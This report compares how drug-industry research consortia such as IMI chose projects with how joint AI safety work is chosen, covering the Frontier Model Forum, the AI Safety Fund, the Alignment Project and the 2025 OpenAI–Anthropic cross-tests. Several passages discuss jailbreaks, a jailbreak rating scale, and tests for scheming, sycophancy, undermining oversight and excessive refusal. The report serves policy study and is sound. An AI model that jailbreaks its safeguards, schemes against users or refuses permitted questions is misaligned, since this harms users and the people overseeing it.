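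The Scientific Committee tried to influence the choice of topics. Minutes from June 2018 show it pleading for earlier contact with the people who wrote the topics. In 2019 it published a paper warning that a project's benefit to public health should be at least as obvious as its commercial benefit. One member told the campaigners that if no company would match the public money, even a project the committee considered useful to society would not happen. Another had commented on several topics and doubted that anyone had taken the comments into account. EFPIA complained in June 2018 that the 37 people shortlisted for the committee had too little industry experience, and asked to review the list.

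The campaigners also tried to show that company control had changed what IMI studied. In May 2019, they searched its project database for the World Health Organization's priority areas.

| Priority area | IMI projects found |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 17 |
| Diabetes | 12 |
| Cancer | 10 |
| Resistance to antimicrobial drugs | 9 |
| Tuberculosis | 2 |
| HIV/AIDS, malaria | 0 or 1 each |
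| Newborn conditions, bleeding after childbirth, hearing loss | 0 each |

Companies were already investing heavily in cancer and diabetes, so the campaigners asked why these fields needed public money. The count is suggestive but crude, because it gives small and large projects the same weight and depends on the words in short project descriptions. For example, a search for ischaemic heart disease found nothing, although IMI listed three projects on cardiovascular disease. Alzheimer's disease is also a poor example of a field that companies would have studied anyway. The campaigners acknowledged in a note that industry had been withdrawing from it because so many drugs had failed.

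The campaigners put more weight on a sentence that EFPIA had published on its website and later removed. In it, EFPIA said that IMI offered large savings in some cases, because its projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". The campaigners called this an admission that IMI subsidised research that companies would have paid for themselves. That may be right, but the sentence also fairly describes why rivals pool precompetitive work. Avoiding duplication is a good reason for companies to collaborate, but it doesn't explain why taxpayers should pay half the cost.

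The evidence that companies dominated the drafting of topics is strong, because the Commission's own evaluators reached the same conclusion. The evidence about the effect on research is weaker. Showing that IMI neglected a disease because of industry's influence would require a list of topics that the Commission or the scientists wanted and the companies refused. The evaluators were less negative overall than the campaigners, and thought that the reasons for creating IMI were valid and that it had produced some very promising results.

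### What the antibiotics projects showed

The campaigners argued that IMI was right to work on antibiotic resistance but had handled it badly. Besides COMBACTE, they described DRIVE-AB, a project on how governments could encourage companies to develop new antibiotics, which earn little because doctors should use them sparingly. The project's partners included seven drug companies and ReAct, a network based at Uppsala University that works on antibiotic resistance.

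The partners disagreed about how governments should pay for new drugs. DRIVE-AB's steering committee favoured market entry rewards, which are large payments to a company when a suitable antibiotic reaches the market. The company would still earn money from sales. ReAct wanted to separate a company's income from both the price and the quantity sold, so that the company would have no reason to charge more or promote heavy use.

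In 2017 DRIVE-AB's steering committee submitted an article to a journal ahead of a G20 summit, with market entry rewards as a main recommendation. ReAct said that the group as a whole had not agreed to the recommendations and that the article didn't make this clear, and it left the project. DRIVE-AB replied that it had needed to give advice in time for governments to use it, but accepted that it should have had a more formal way of reaching agreement. Its final report in January 2018 gave more space to the disagreements, though ReAct still objected to the recommendations.

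DRIVE-AB was an odd choice for precompetitive research. All the companies would gain from larger rewards, so they weren't competing with one another over it, but their interests conflicted with those of the governments that would pay. DRIVE-AB would easily have passed a test based only on whether a project favours one company over its rivals.

These two cases support the charge that companies could dominate a project once it had started. They are poor evidence that companies kept subjects off the agenda, since both the Commission and the companies wanted work on antibiotics. The Mario Negri Institute reported no such trouble in the other IMI projects it took part in. Those projects involved laboratory research rather than trials of a company's drug, which suggests that the product caused the conflict.

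### The proposal on epidemic preparedness

The campaigners' most striking example was epidemic preparedness. In March 2018 the Commission proposed that IMI take this up as a "regulatory topic", which probably meant work on the rules for testing and approving medicines. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in the main text of its report that industry "rejected the idea". The report appeared during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which made the claim very damaging.

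The minutes of the board meeting, quoted in an endnote to the same report, are milder. EFPIA's companies did not support "the scope of a regulatory topic as proposed by the Commission", but they considered modernising regulation very important, and the board would discuss it further. The minutes also record that IMI would stay in contact with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, but expected no immediate joint investment.

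The companies therefore declined one version of one topic, not all research on epidemics. IMI's ZAPI project was already studying diseases that spread from animals to people, including Middle East respiratory syndrome, which is caused by a coronavirus. The decision probably made little difference to Covid-19. IMI's second call had taken more than a year from publication to the start of research, so a topic the board approved in 2018 might have produced few results by January 2020. Work on regulation also would not have supplied a vaccine.

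Even so, the case helps show how IMI chose its projects. The Commission, which held half the votes, proposed a subject of obvious public importance. The companies did not support its scope, and it did not go ahead in that form. The first programme's agendas named no topic that companies had declined, so this case provides an example. The quoted minutes do not include the companies' reasons or any sign that the topic threatened anyone's product. The companies may have thought it was too broad, or a job for governments.

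### How IMI, the Commission and EFPIA replied

IMI's office had answered some of the criticisms in September 2019, before the report came out. It told the campaigners that its purpose was to improve the health of European citizens, and that it avoided duplicating other EU programmes. One of those programmes paid for trials of treatments for diseases of poverty. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the gaps in the campaigners' table. The campaigners replied that HIV infections were rising in parts of Europe, and that the programme for diseases of poverty concentrated on clinical trials and did not cover earlier research.

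The Governing Board told the campaigners that the Commission held half the votes and that "no decision can be adopted there if the Commission does not agree". It also said that EFPIA had developed the agenda with the Commission, and that the agenda matched the priorities of the EU and the World Health Organization. The voting rules are a defence against the charge that companies could impose a topic on the public side, but not against the charge that they could keep one out, because EFPIA had the same power to refuse.

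The Commission seems to have been more concerned about IMI's reputation than about the balance of power. After the 2017 evaluations, its research department complained that the evaluations did not clearly show what IMI had achieved. It suggested that IMI publish a fact sheet alongside them, and IMI responded with a 21-page brochure. The board also adopted a plan to involve its advisers more, and one member of the Scientific Committee told the campaigners that communication had improved.

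EFPIA responded on 25 May 2020 (*EFPIA slams Corporate Europe Observatory report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative*, The Pharma Letter, 2020). It called the report a biased misrepresentation and listed the output of more than 100 projects, including 136 validated biomarkers and eight new clinical trial networks. Its count of 69 new drug targets appears to include 34 laboratory models and tools that aren't targets. The list is still evidence that IMI produced useful work, but EFPIA did not discuss who had chosen the topics, the role of the Strategic Governing Groups or the proposal on epidemics.

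Corporate Europe Observatory exchanged letters with IMI and published a new version of the report on 10 July, with a different subtitle for its section on Ebola. The campaigners had argued that IMI acted too late because companies ignored the disease until an outbreak made it commercially interesting. They were right that IMI's original agenda left out Ebola, but they admitted in a note that the World Health Organization's priority list did too, so following that list would not have prepared IMI for the outbreak. The EU approved Merck's Ebola vaccine in November 2019 and Johnson & Johnson's in July 2020.

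### What changed in the Innovative Health Initiative

The partners had started planning IHI in 2018. The Commission and EFPIA held at least six meetings about it between October and December that year, some with other industry groups that EFPIA had chosen. EFPIA and its industry partners then drafted the research agenda, and EFPIA ran the public consultation on the draft. An alliance of campaign groups asked the Commission for priorities based on public health needs and for more balanced governance, according to SOMO's *Letter about European Partnership on Innovative Health*. (SOMO, a Dutch centre that studies multinational companies, belonged to the alliance.)

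| | IMI2 | IHI |
|---|---|---|
| Industry founders | EFPIA | EFPIA and trade associations for medical devices, imaging and biotechnology |
| Sources of ideas for topics | Mostly company-dominated groups | Industry associations, the Commission, and anyone in health or research |
| Scientific advice | A committee of up to 11 experts | A Science and Innovation Panel that also includes representatives of the Commission, industry and national governments |
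| Access to new treatments | No general condition on price | A legal requirement concerning affordability, availability and accessibility |

Adding other industries to the board should make it harder for drug companies to treat their own view of competition as everyone's, because someone is more likely to notice when a tool that drug companies want to share is another firm's product. But the industries together still had half the votes and the Commission had the other half, so a subject that industry didn't want could still fail, as it could under IMI2.

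The Scientific Committee had complained of too little contact with the board. The new panel brought the advisers closer to the decision-makers by including representatives of the organisations that run IHI. These representatives can explain what a company or the Commission wants from a proposal while the scientists are still discussing it. But the panel is less independent, because industry helps write its opinions on ideas that come from industry.

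### The panel's opinion of September 2025

The panel met on 17 September 2025 to consider eight preliminary ideas for 2026. Three came from the industry associations and five from the Commission, according to IHI (2025). The panel received the papers only the day before, which it called unfortunate. That left its members little time to check whose products each idea would affect.

One industry idea, the "European Accelerator", would create a single place where start-ups could find laboratory space, support and partners to help them develop products from research through to clinical trials. The panel welcomed the aim but thought the plan was heavily driven by industry. It questioned whether IHI was the right body for the job, and asked how the accelerator would connect with universities, which activities IHI would pay for and what role precompetitive research would have.

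It was a good question because a start-up often has only one product. Advice on regulation or shared laboratory equipment could help every start-up in the scheme, but paying for one company's trial would help that company against its competitors, including start-ups outside the scheme. Large companies that supported the accelerator might also learn early about firms they could buy or compete with. The panel did not propose a rule for separating these activities. It concluded that IHI could run a pilot with committed private partners, with most of the money going to start-ups. It suggested judging the pilot's success by how many start-ups moved through successive stages of investment, which would measure commercial progress but not whether the research was useful to anyone else.

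Competition came up twice more at the meeting. Members discussing EASYGEN, an IHI project to build a device that lets hospitals make cell therapies for cancer, asked whether academic centres might compete with one another. The panel also discussed a Commission proposal to replace animal tests with other methods. Seventeen years after the first agenda, it advised IHI to define the precompetitive space clearly, because companies in that field compete.

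The panel was at least as critical of the Commission's ideas as of industry's. It found that a plan for genetic research in Africa did not fit IHI's framework well and that a proposal on the cybersecurity of medical devices lacked detail. The panel only advised the board, which could decide otherwise.

The panel also reviewed five ideas from outside the partnership. It judged two unsuitable, kept one on condition that its scope changed, and agreed on a response to the most recent. The fifth had already received a favourable opinion, and IHI was assessing it for a possible call in late 2026. A university could now send an idea that fitted no published topic directly to IHI, but the idea would still need support from both industry and the Commission to become a project.

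## 2015 to 2026: how joint AI safety projects have been chosen

In February 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, received a study of how drug companies do research together. *Pre-competitive Collaboration in Pharma* (Gastfriend and Lee, 2015) reviewed eight collaborations, including the Biomarkers Consortium and IMI, and drew a lesson for AI safety research. AI safety research looks for ways to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their developers' intentions.

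### What the 2015 study recommended

Gastfriend and Lee called AI safety research a public good for the industry and compared it with the basic academic research that drug companies build on. If one developer published a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its users, every other developer could use it without paying for it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, which is the usual argument for a common fund. Gastfriend and Lee expected companies to join out of self-interest, because each would pay less by pooling money and staff time and sharing the results.

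They thought it best to keep patents out of safety research. Failing that, the joint body could own any inventions and license them to its members, so that members would not have to negotiate with one another. This was stricter than the Biomarkers Consortium's practice, which let inventors keep ownership. They also urged the institute to consider offering prizes instead of grants.

Gastfriend and Lee discussed AI in only one paragraph of a study otherwise about drugs, and did not explain who would choose the AI projects. They noted that companies drafted IMI's call topics, and credited this with keeping industry engaged. They described the Biomarkers Consortium's four steering committees but not the tests those committees applied. The challenges they listed for any consortium included defining the precompetitive domain and deciding how members make decisions, but they proposed no solution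 to either for AI. A prize removes the need to choose among proposals, but someone still has to choose the problem and judge the entries.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a standing consortium in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy such models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. Universities, charities and government agencies can't be members.

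Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has a representative on its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, at least four of whom worked in policy or public affairs. Microsoft's representative was its chief responsible AI officer. None of the six had a title that suggested a job in research. By contrast, the directors of three NIH institutes sat on the Biomarkers Consortium's executive committee in 2010.

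When the Frontier Model Forum appointed its first executive director, it promised an advisory board with "a range of perspectives and expertise" (*Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*). It may never have set one up. The governance description in the Forum's *Our mission* includes only the executive director and the board of member representatives.

Meta may have left the Frontier Model Forum, though the Forum doesn't seem to have announced a departure. A list of names on the Forum's homepage in August 2026 omitted Meta. Executives from the other five companies endorsed a new framework that the Forum released late that year, but nobody from Meta did.

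Members' fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. That is too little to run large experiments. Most of its work is getting the members' specialists to agree on methods and write them down.

### How the Forum picks its subjects

The Frontier Model Forum said in August 2024 that it had set up a standing group of its members' own biosafety experts and was starting a similar one for cyber risks. It invited specialists from universities, industry and government to workshops. At the end of 2025 the Forum had four workstreams, on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of the models themselves, and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks. In the biology workstream, experts from the member companies and outside biosafety experts met every two months. Outsiders could therefore influence what a document recommended, but there is no public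 account of who decides which documents the Forum will write, or of any subject it considered and dropped.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. Most concern misuse or ways of testing models. Rivals can easily share work on these subjects, for much the same reason that kidney damage was a good subject for the Biomarkers Consortium. A developer doesn't want its own model to help someone make a biological weapon, and it gains no customers if a rival's model does.

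One recent project closely resembles biomarker validation. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Companies and outside researchers find many jailbreaks, and two teams may disagree about how serious one is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a common scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum planned to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, much as a biomarker project compares readings from different laboratories.

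The Forum invited public comments on the scale until 21 December 2026, and said it would review them "in consultation with our members". Outside researchers can therefore propose changes, but the member companies help decide whether to accept them, and a company might prefer a scale that rates jailbreaks of its own models as mild.

A brief from February 2026 dealt with adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission. This can be a safety problem if the copy lacks the original's safeguards, and a commercial problem because the copy may compete with the original. All the members could gain from preventing distillation of this kind, so a project to prevent it would pass a test that excludes projects favouring one member over another. IMI's project on rewards for new antibiotics would have passed for the same reason.

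### What members tell one another

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that it had spent the previous year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

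- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, and the people behind them.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with chemical or biological weapons, to carry out serious cyberattacks or to act autonomously in ways that could cause large-scale harm.

Sharing is voluntary, so each company decides what to offer. The lawyers and experts did the screening when they fixed the categories, so the agreement is more like IMI's agenda than the Biomarkers Consortium's review of each proposal. No outside body appears to check whether a member is holding something back.

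The categories differ in competitive sensitivity. A company that reports a jailbreak admits a weakness, but the technique may also work on its rivals' models, and all of them want to stop it. Reporting a worrying capability in an unreleased model is more sensitive because it shows rivals how far the company's research has got. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covered, and gave as examples security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no example of a capability, so it's hard to tell how much members have shared in that most sensitive category.

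The public can see the categories but not the exchanges, and the text of the agreement does not appear to be public either. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The Forum wrote that its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it did not explain how. It has used the shared information to write guidance for members on requests that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes, and it planned to let other frontier developers join a trial.

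### The AI Safety Fund and its lost administrator

The Forum's founders also funded outside researchers. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit separate from the companies, would run it with help from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. The Forum did not name the committee's members in its announcement.

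The AI Safety Fund's approach was close to the drug model, with a neutral convener between the companies and the scientists. The fund chose broad subjects and suggested projects, but researchers could propose others within the same subjects. The suggestions in its *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity included testing whether a model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon, and finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Another call, in December 2024, covered AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It suggested work on verifying an agent's identity and on keeping human oversight effective as agents become more autonomous. Unlike in IMI, no company had to commit its own staff before a subject could go ahead.

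The fund's reviewers judged proposals on eight criteria: impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, plans for peer review, technical qualifications, ethics, equity and accessibility. None concerned competition between the companies that financed it. The accessibility criterion came closest to a test of what was safe to share. Researchers had to release their work openly unless that would endanger people or their privacy, in which case they had to justify limiting access. The fund considered what a result would reveal to an attacker, rather than to a commercial rival as a drug consortium would.

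The results suggest that reviewers took this seriously. One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, build a 322-question test on practical problems in virus research. SecureBio made the test available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but at the end of 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether they were too dangerous to release.

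Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The deadlines for the second round had passed by then, but no one had received a grant. That November, the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 projects. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the projects were selected from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers, so it is unclear whether Meridian's committee or the Forum's own staff made the final choice.

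The change weakened the fund's independence. In its 2024 calls for proposals, the fund told applicants that it was independent of its donors and that criticizing them would not rule out a grant. Now the body in charge of the money answers to a board on which all four corporate donors have seats, so the separation that made the promise believable is gone. This doesn't show that anyone has interfered. The winners include several universities, as well as Apollo Research and FAR.AI, two non-profits that look for faults in companies' models.

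The Frontier Model Forum put the fund's total at $12 million in its annual report, and the two rounds came to about $9.2 million, which leaves about $2.8 million before running costs. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remainder is for narrow projects on "urgent bottlenecks", but does not explain who identifies a bottleneck or whether researchers can apply.

### Two rivals test each other's models

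In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried cooperating more directly by running their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so that the other could study how the models themselves behaved.

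Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to the project themselves, without a committee, and each picked the tests it would run. Anthropic tested for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. OpenAI tested whether models obeyed the right instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts and schemed against their users.

By the standards of the drug consortia, this project was sensitive because it compared products, as the proposed study of blood tests for tumour cells would have done. The published results included unflattering findings. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some of OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests.

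The terms made the risk tolerable. Anthropic and OpenAI tested only models that had already been released, so neither learned much about the other's plans. Each also had reason to be fair, because the other was testing its models and about to publish the results. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had since cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the two matters were unrelated. Even so, the episode shows that safety testing can come close to studying a competitor's product.

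This arrangement was quick and produced more public detail about the companies' models than the Forum's confidential exchanges did. But it depended on the goodwill of two firms, and nobody outside them could suggest a test or learn whether they had agreed to leave one out.

### A government fund that companies help to pay for

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched a research fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and was in charge of choosing its projects. The fund began with about £15 million and supports research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and on controlling systems that might not. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

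The institute published a research agenda that set out problems in fields from complexity theory to cognitive science and invited researchers to propose ways of solving them. The fund's outside advisers include Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, and academic experts in AI often have ties to the companies.

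OpenAI joined the funders in February 2026 with £5.6 million, bringing the total to about £27 million, and the fund announced its first 60 projects. OpenAI said its money would support more of the projects the fund had already vetted and would not affect how it selected them. Companies therefore had a much smaller role than in IMI, where they wrote the topics, or in the Biomarkers Consortium, where they could refuse to pay for a particular project. AI companies could still decline to contribute in future if they disliked what the institute chose.

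Competitive sensitivity matters less in such a fund because outside researchers do the work and companies don't have to reveal anything. But those researchers can't easily answer questions that require a developer's private data or unreleased models.

### The Singapore Consensus and the missing agenda

IMI could fund only subjects that its agenda covered. Joint AI safety research has no binding agenda like this. The closest document is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues published in May 2025. It came out of a conference in Singapore that April, where the more than 100 participants from 11 countries included researchers from rival American companies and from Chinese universities.

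The document divides the field into three parts: assessing how dangerous a system is, developing systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after deployment by monitoring them and stepping in when something goes wrong. Each part contains many research problems, but the document doesn't rank them or assign them to anyone.

Its treatment of competition is more useful for choosing joint projects. The paper describes "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies or countries have their own reasons to share research because it gives little competitive advantage and benefits everyone. Boeing and Airbus, for comparison, compete to sell aircraft but share information about safety. The paper's examples include some methods of verifying what a developer has done, standards for managing risk and ways of evaluating it.

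This is close to the definition of precompetitive research in IMI's 2008 agenda, and it has the same weakness, which is that only the companies know what they would mind sharing. "Ways of evaluating risk" could include both a public set of questions and a private test that reveals what a company's next model can do. The drug consortia used committees and call topics to separate such cases. The Singapore Consensus created no committees or call topics, and it didn't commit any company to pay for or take part in anything.

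The other candidates are narrower. The Alignment Project's agenda sets out what one funder wants from applicants. The Forum's workstreams show only the subjects its members have already taken up. A researcher who thinks frontier developers have neglected a problem therefore has no common agenda to amend or single committee to petition.

### The standards body planned for 2027

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Google and Anthropic to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told a briefing in Washington that the three companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

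Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. The Information reported this in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. The companies modeled the authority on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would write common rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and determining who may work as an outside auditor, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Its enforcement powers were still unclear.

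Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes the failure to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

This would be a standards body rather than a research consortium, but its choice of standards could strongly influence what researchers work on. If it required a test for some dangerous ability, every company it covered would need a good way to run that test, and researchers would have a reason to develop one.

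The plan did not say who would make that choice. Members of the working group disagreed about whether the authority should run tests itself, and they had not settled how to divide the work with the US government centre that already tests models. They also had not decided who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first assessments but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that such developers would have to follow rules they had not helped write. The group had discussed possible leaders and scientific advisers from outside the three companies but had not approached all of them. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

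### Present practice

In the table, "no public information" marks each point that the organisers do not appear to have explained publicly.

| Joint work | Who proposes | Who screens | Test applied | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum workstreams | No public information on who makes the first proposal | Member companies' experts, with outsiders at workshops; no public information on who gives final approval | Relevance to serious risks to public safety and security; no public information on any test of competitive sensitivity | Briefs, technical reports and the jailbreak scale; no public information on rejected subjects |
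| Forum information-sharing agreement | Each member decides what to offer | Members' experts and lawyers set the scope; no public information on checks of each exchange | Whether the information fits one of three categories | The categories and general progress; no public information on individual exchanges |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | The fund listed subjects; outside researchers proposed projects | Reviewers; no public information on their names | Eight criteria, none on competition | Calls, criteria and winners; no public information on rejected proposals |
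| AI Safety Fund, remaining money | No public information | The Forum manages the money; no public information on reviewers | Narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks | The general purpose only |
| OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations, 2025 | The two companies | The two companies; no public information on how they approved the tests | No public information on any test of competitive sensitivity | Methods and findings from both sides; no public information on tests they left out |
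| Alignment Project | The institute set the agenda; outside researchers proposed projects | The institute, with advice from outside experts | Relevance to the problems of alignment and control in the agenda | The agenda, the advisers and the funded projects |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers at an international conference | Nobody, since it funds no projects | Mutual interest among rivals, as a guide only | The full document |
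| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A working group from three companies | No public information | No public information | Press reports and brief company statements |

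## Whether the drug model would work for AI safety projects

Frontier developers have some of the same reasons to pool safety research that led drug companies to pool their work on kidney damage. A fault one company finds in its model may also exist in its rivals' models. If that company doesn't share what it found, each rival may have to discover the fault for itself, as drug companies separately discovered the problems with targets that others had already abandoned.

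*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways for developers to work together. They could test one another's models, which may reveal faults that a company's own staff miss. They could report accidents and near misses so that others don't repeat them. They could also pool computing power for safety tests, which would support smaller companies, or build models together solely for these tests. Felstead thinks US courts would probably uphold most of this work, but a company unsure of the law may decide that the risk of an investigation outweighs the benefit. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what antitrust law allows.

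A committee with a published procedure could reduce that doubt. Lawyers could settle what each kind of project may share, and later projects could reuse those terms, as later Biomarkers Consortium projects did after the adiponectin study. Outside researchers would also have somewhere to send a proposal, which the existing AI bodies mostly don't offer.

### When a safety method improves the product

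The main objection is that a method that makes a model safer may also make it sell better. Training from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an influential version of this method in 2017. Part of their aim was safety, because people often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do but can recognise it when they see it. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used a similar method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

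A committee applying the Biomarkers Consortium's tests in 2017 would probably have approved the project. The science was sound, the experiments used simulated robots and video games, and neither company was selling a chatbot. Five years later, the method was an important part of a commercial product. Safety methods often become part of the model. Drug committees seldom had this problem in the same form, because a biomarker can shorten a drug's trials but doesn't become part of the drug.

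In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the overlap. For each of 26 chat models, they combined scores on 12 tests of knowledge, language and reasoning into one capability score. They then checked whether the more capable models also scored higher on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They used a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures. 100 percent means the same order, −100 percent means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relationship. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

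| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | People vote for its answers over another model's | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
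| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

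These figures don't directly show which projects are safe for rivals to share. A high correlation means that more capable models tend to score better on a benchmark, not that a new safety method makes a model more capable. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated only weakly with capability, but that resistance may still help a company win business customers. The models are also old, and newer ones might produce different figures.

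The correlations are more useful for deciding what needs joint funding. If larger models are better at avoiding misconceptions, companies will make that progress for commercial reasons. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a joint project on sycophancy is less likely to fund progress that would have happened anyway. Critics accused IMI of funding research that companies would have done on their own.

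### How AI differs from drug development

Drugs took so long to reach the market that a two-year study could still help with compounds already in trials. AI models change much faster. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in the summer of 2025, and a year later Anthropic had reached Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. An AI committee as slow as IMI's early calls would often approve studies of models that companies would replace before the work began. The committee would need standing agreements and quick decisions, and it should favour problems that remain as models improve, as Ren and colleagues recommend for safety research in general.

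Frontier AI also has far fewer rival companies than the drug industry. The Biomarkers Consortium had 22 company members in 2010, while the Frontier Model Forum has five or six. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) explains that a few companies tend to dominate the market for the most capable models because training a model costs a great deal, serving each additional user costs little, and the first companies to succeed gain an advantage. Vipra and Korinek thought competition might push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A few dominant firms might take more account of the harm their models could do, but a fault in one widely used model could then affect much of the economy.

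A small group can agree more quickly than a large one, but in a small group it is harder to conceal which company supplied which result. An agreement among all the leading AI developers also covers most of the market, so a competition authority has more reason to worry about it than about four drug companies pooling old diabetes trials.

Patents matter less in AI than in drug development, which removes one source of disputes but makes disclosure riskier. A patent protects a drug even after its chemical structure is public. AI developers protect many of their training methods by keeping them secret, and a company can't regain that protection once its rivals have learned the method.

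The drug consortia also had a regulator to satisfy. The FDA could qualify a biomarker or change its guidance, so companies knew what a successful project might gain them. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before release, so nobody is obliged to accept the results of a shared safety test. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Felstead's paper notes that such rules can push companies towards common safety practices. The standards authority that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning might have the same effect in the United States.

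AI safety results such as working jailbreaks can be dangerous to publish, whereas a better test for kidney damage would be hard to misuse. The drug committees' criteria did not cover this risk. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) includes criteria that do, such as whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to cause harm. It finds that shared protocols and ways of verifying what an AI developer has done may be suitable subjects for joint research.

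A committee of companies could use all three criteria, but it would need different thresholds, because companies in one country can enforce contracts against one another in court and rival governments usually can't. One criterion, exposure of sensitive information, is close to what the drug committees meant by competitive sensitivity. The other two would be new.

### Four proposals as an illustration

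The table applies the Biomarkers Consortium's three tests from 2010 and its exclusion rule to four imagined AI proposals, replacing "compounds" with "models". The judgements are illustrative, and a real committee might decide differently.

| Proposal | Scientific merit | Precompetitive quality | Feasibility | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common format for incident reports | Modest, but other research needs it | Good | High | Approve |
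| Joint tests for dangerous capabilities | High | Good for the tests, poor for scores on unreleased models | High if the questions stay private | Approve, with limits on who sees the scores |
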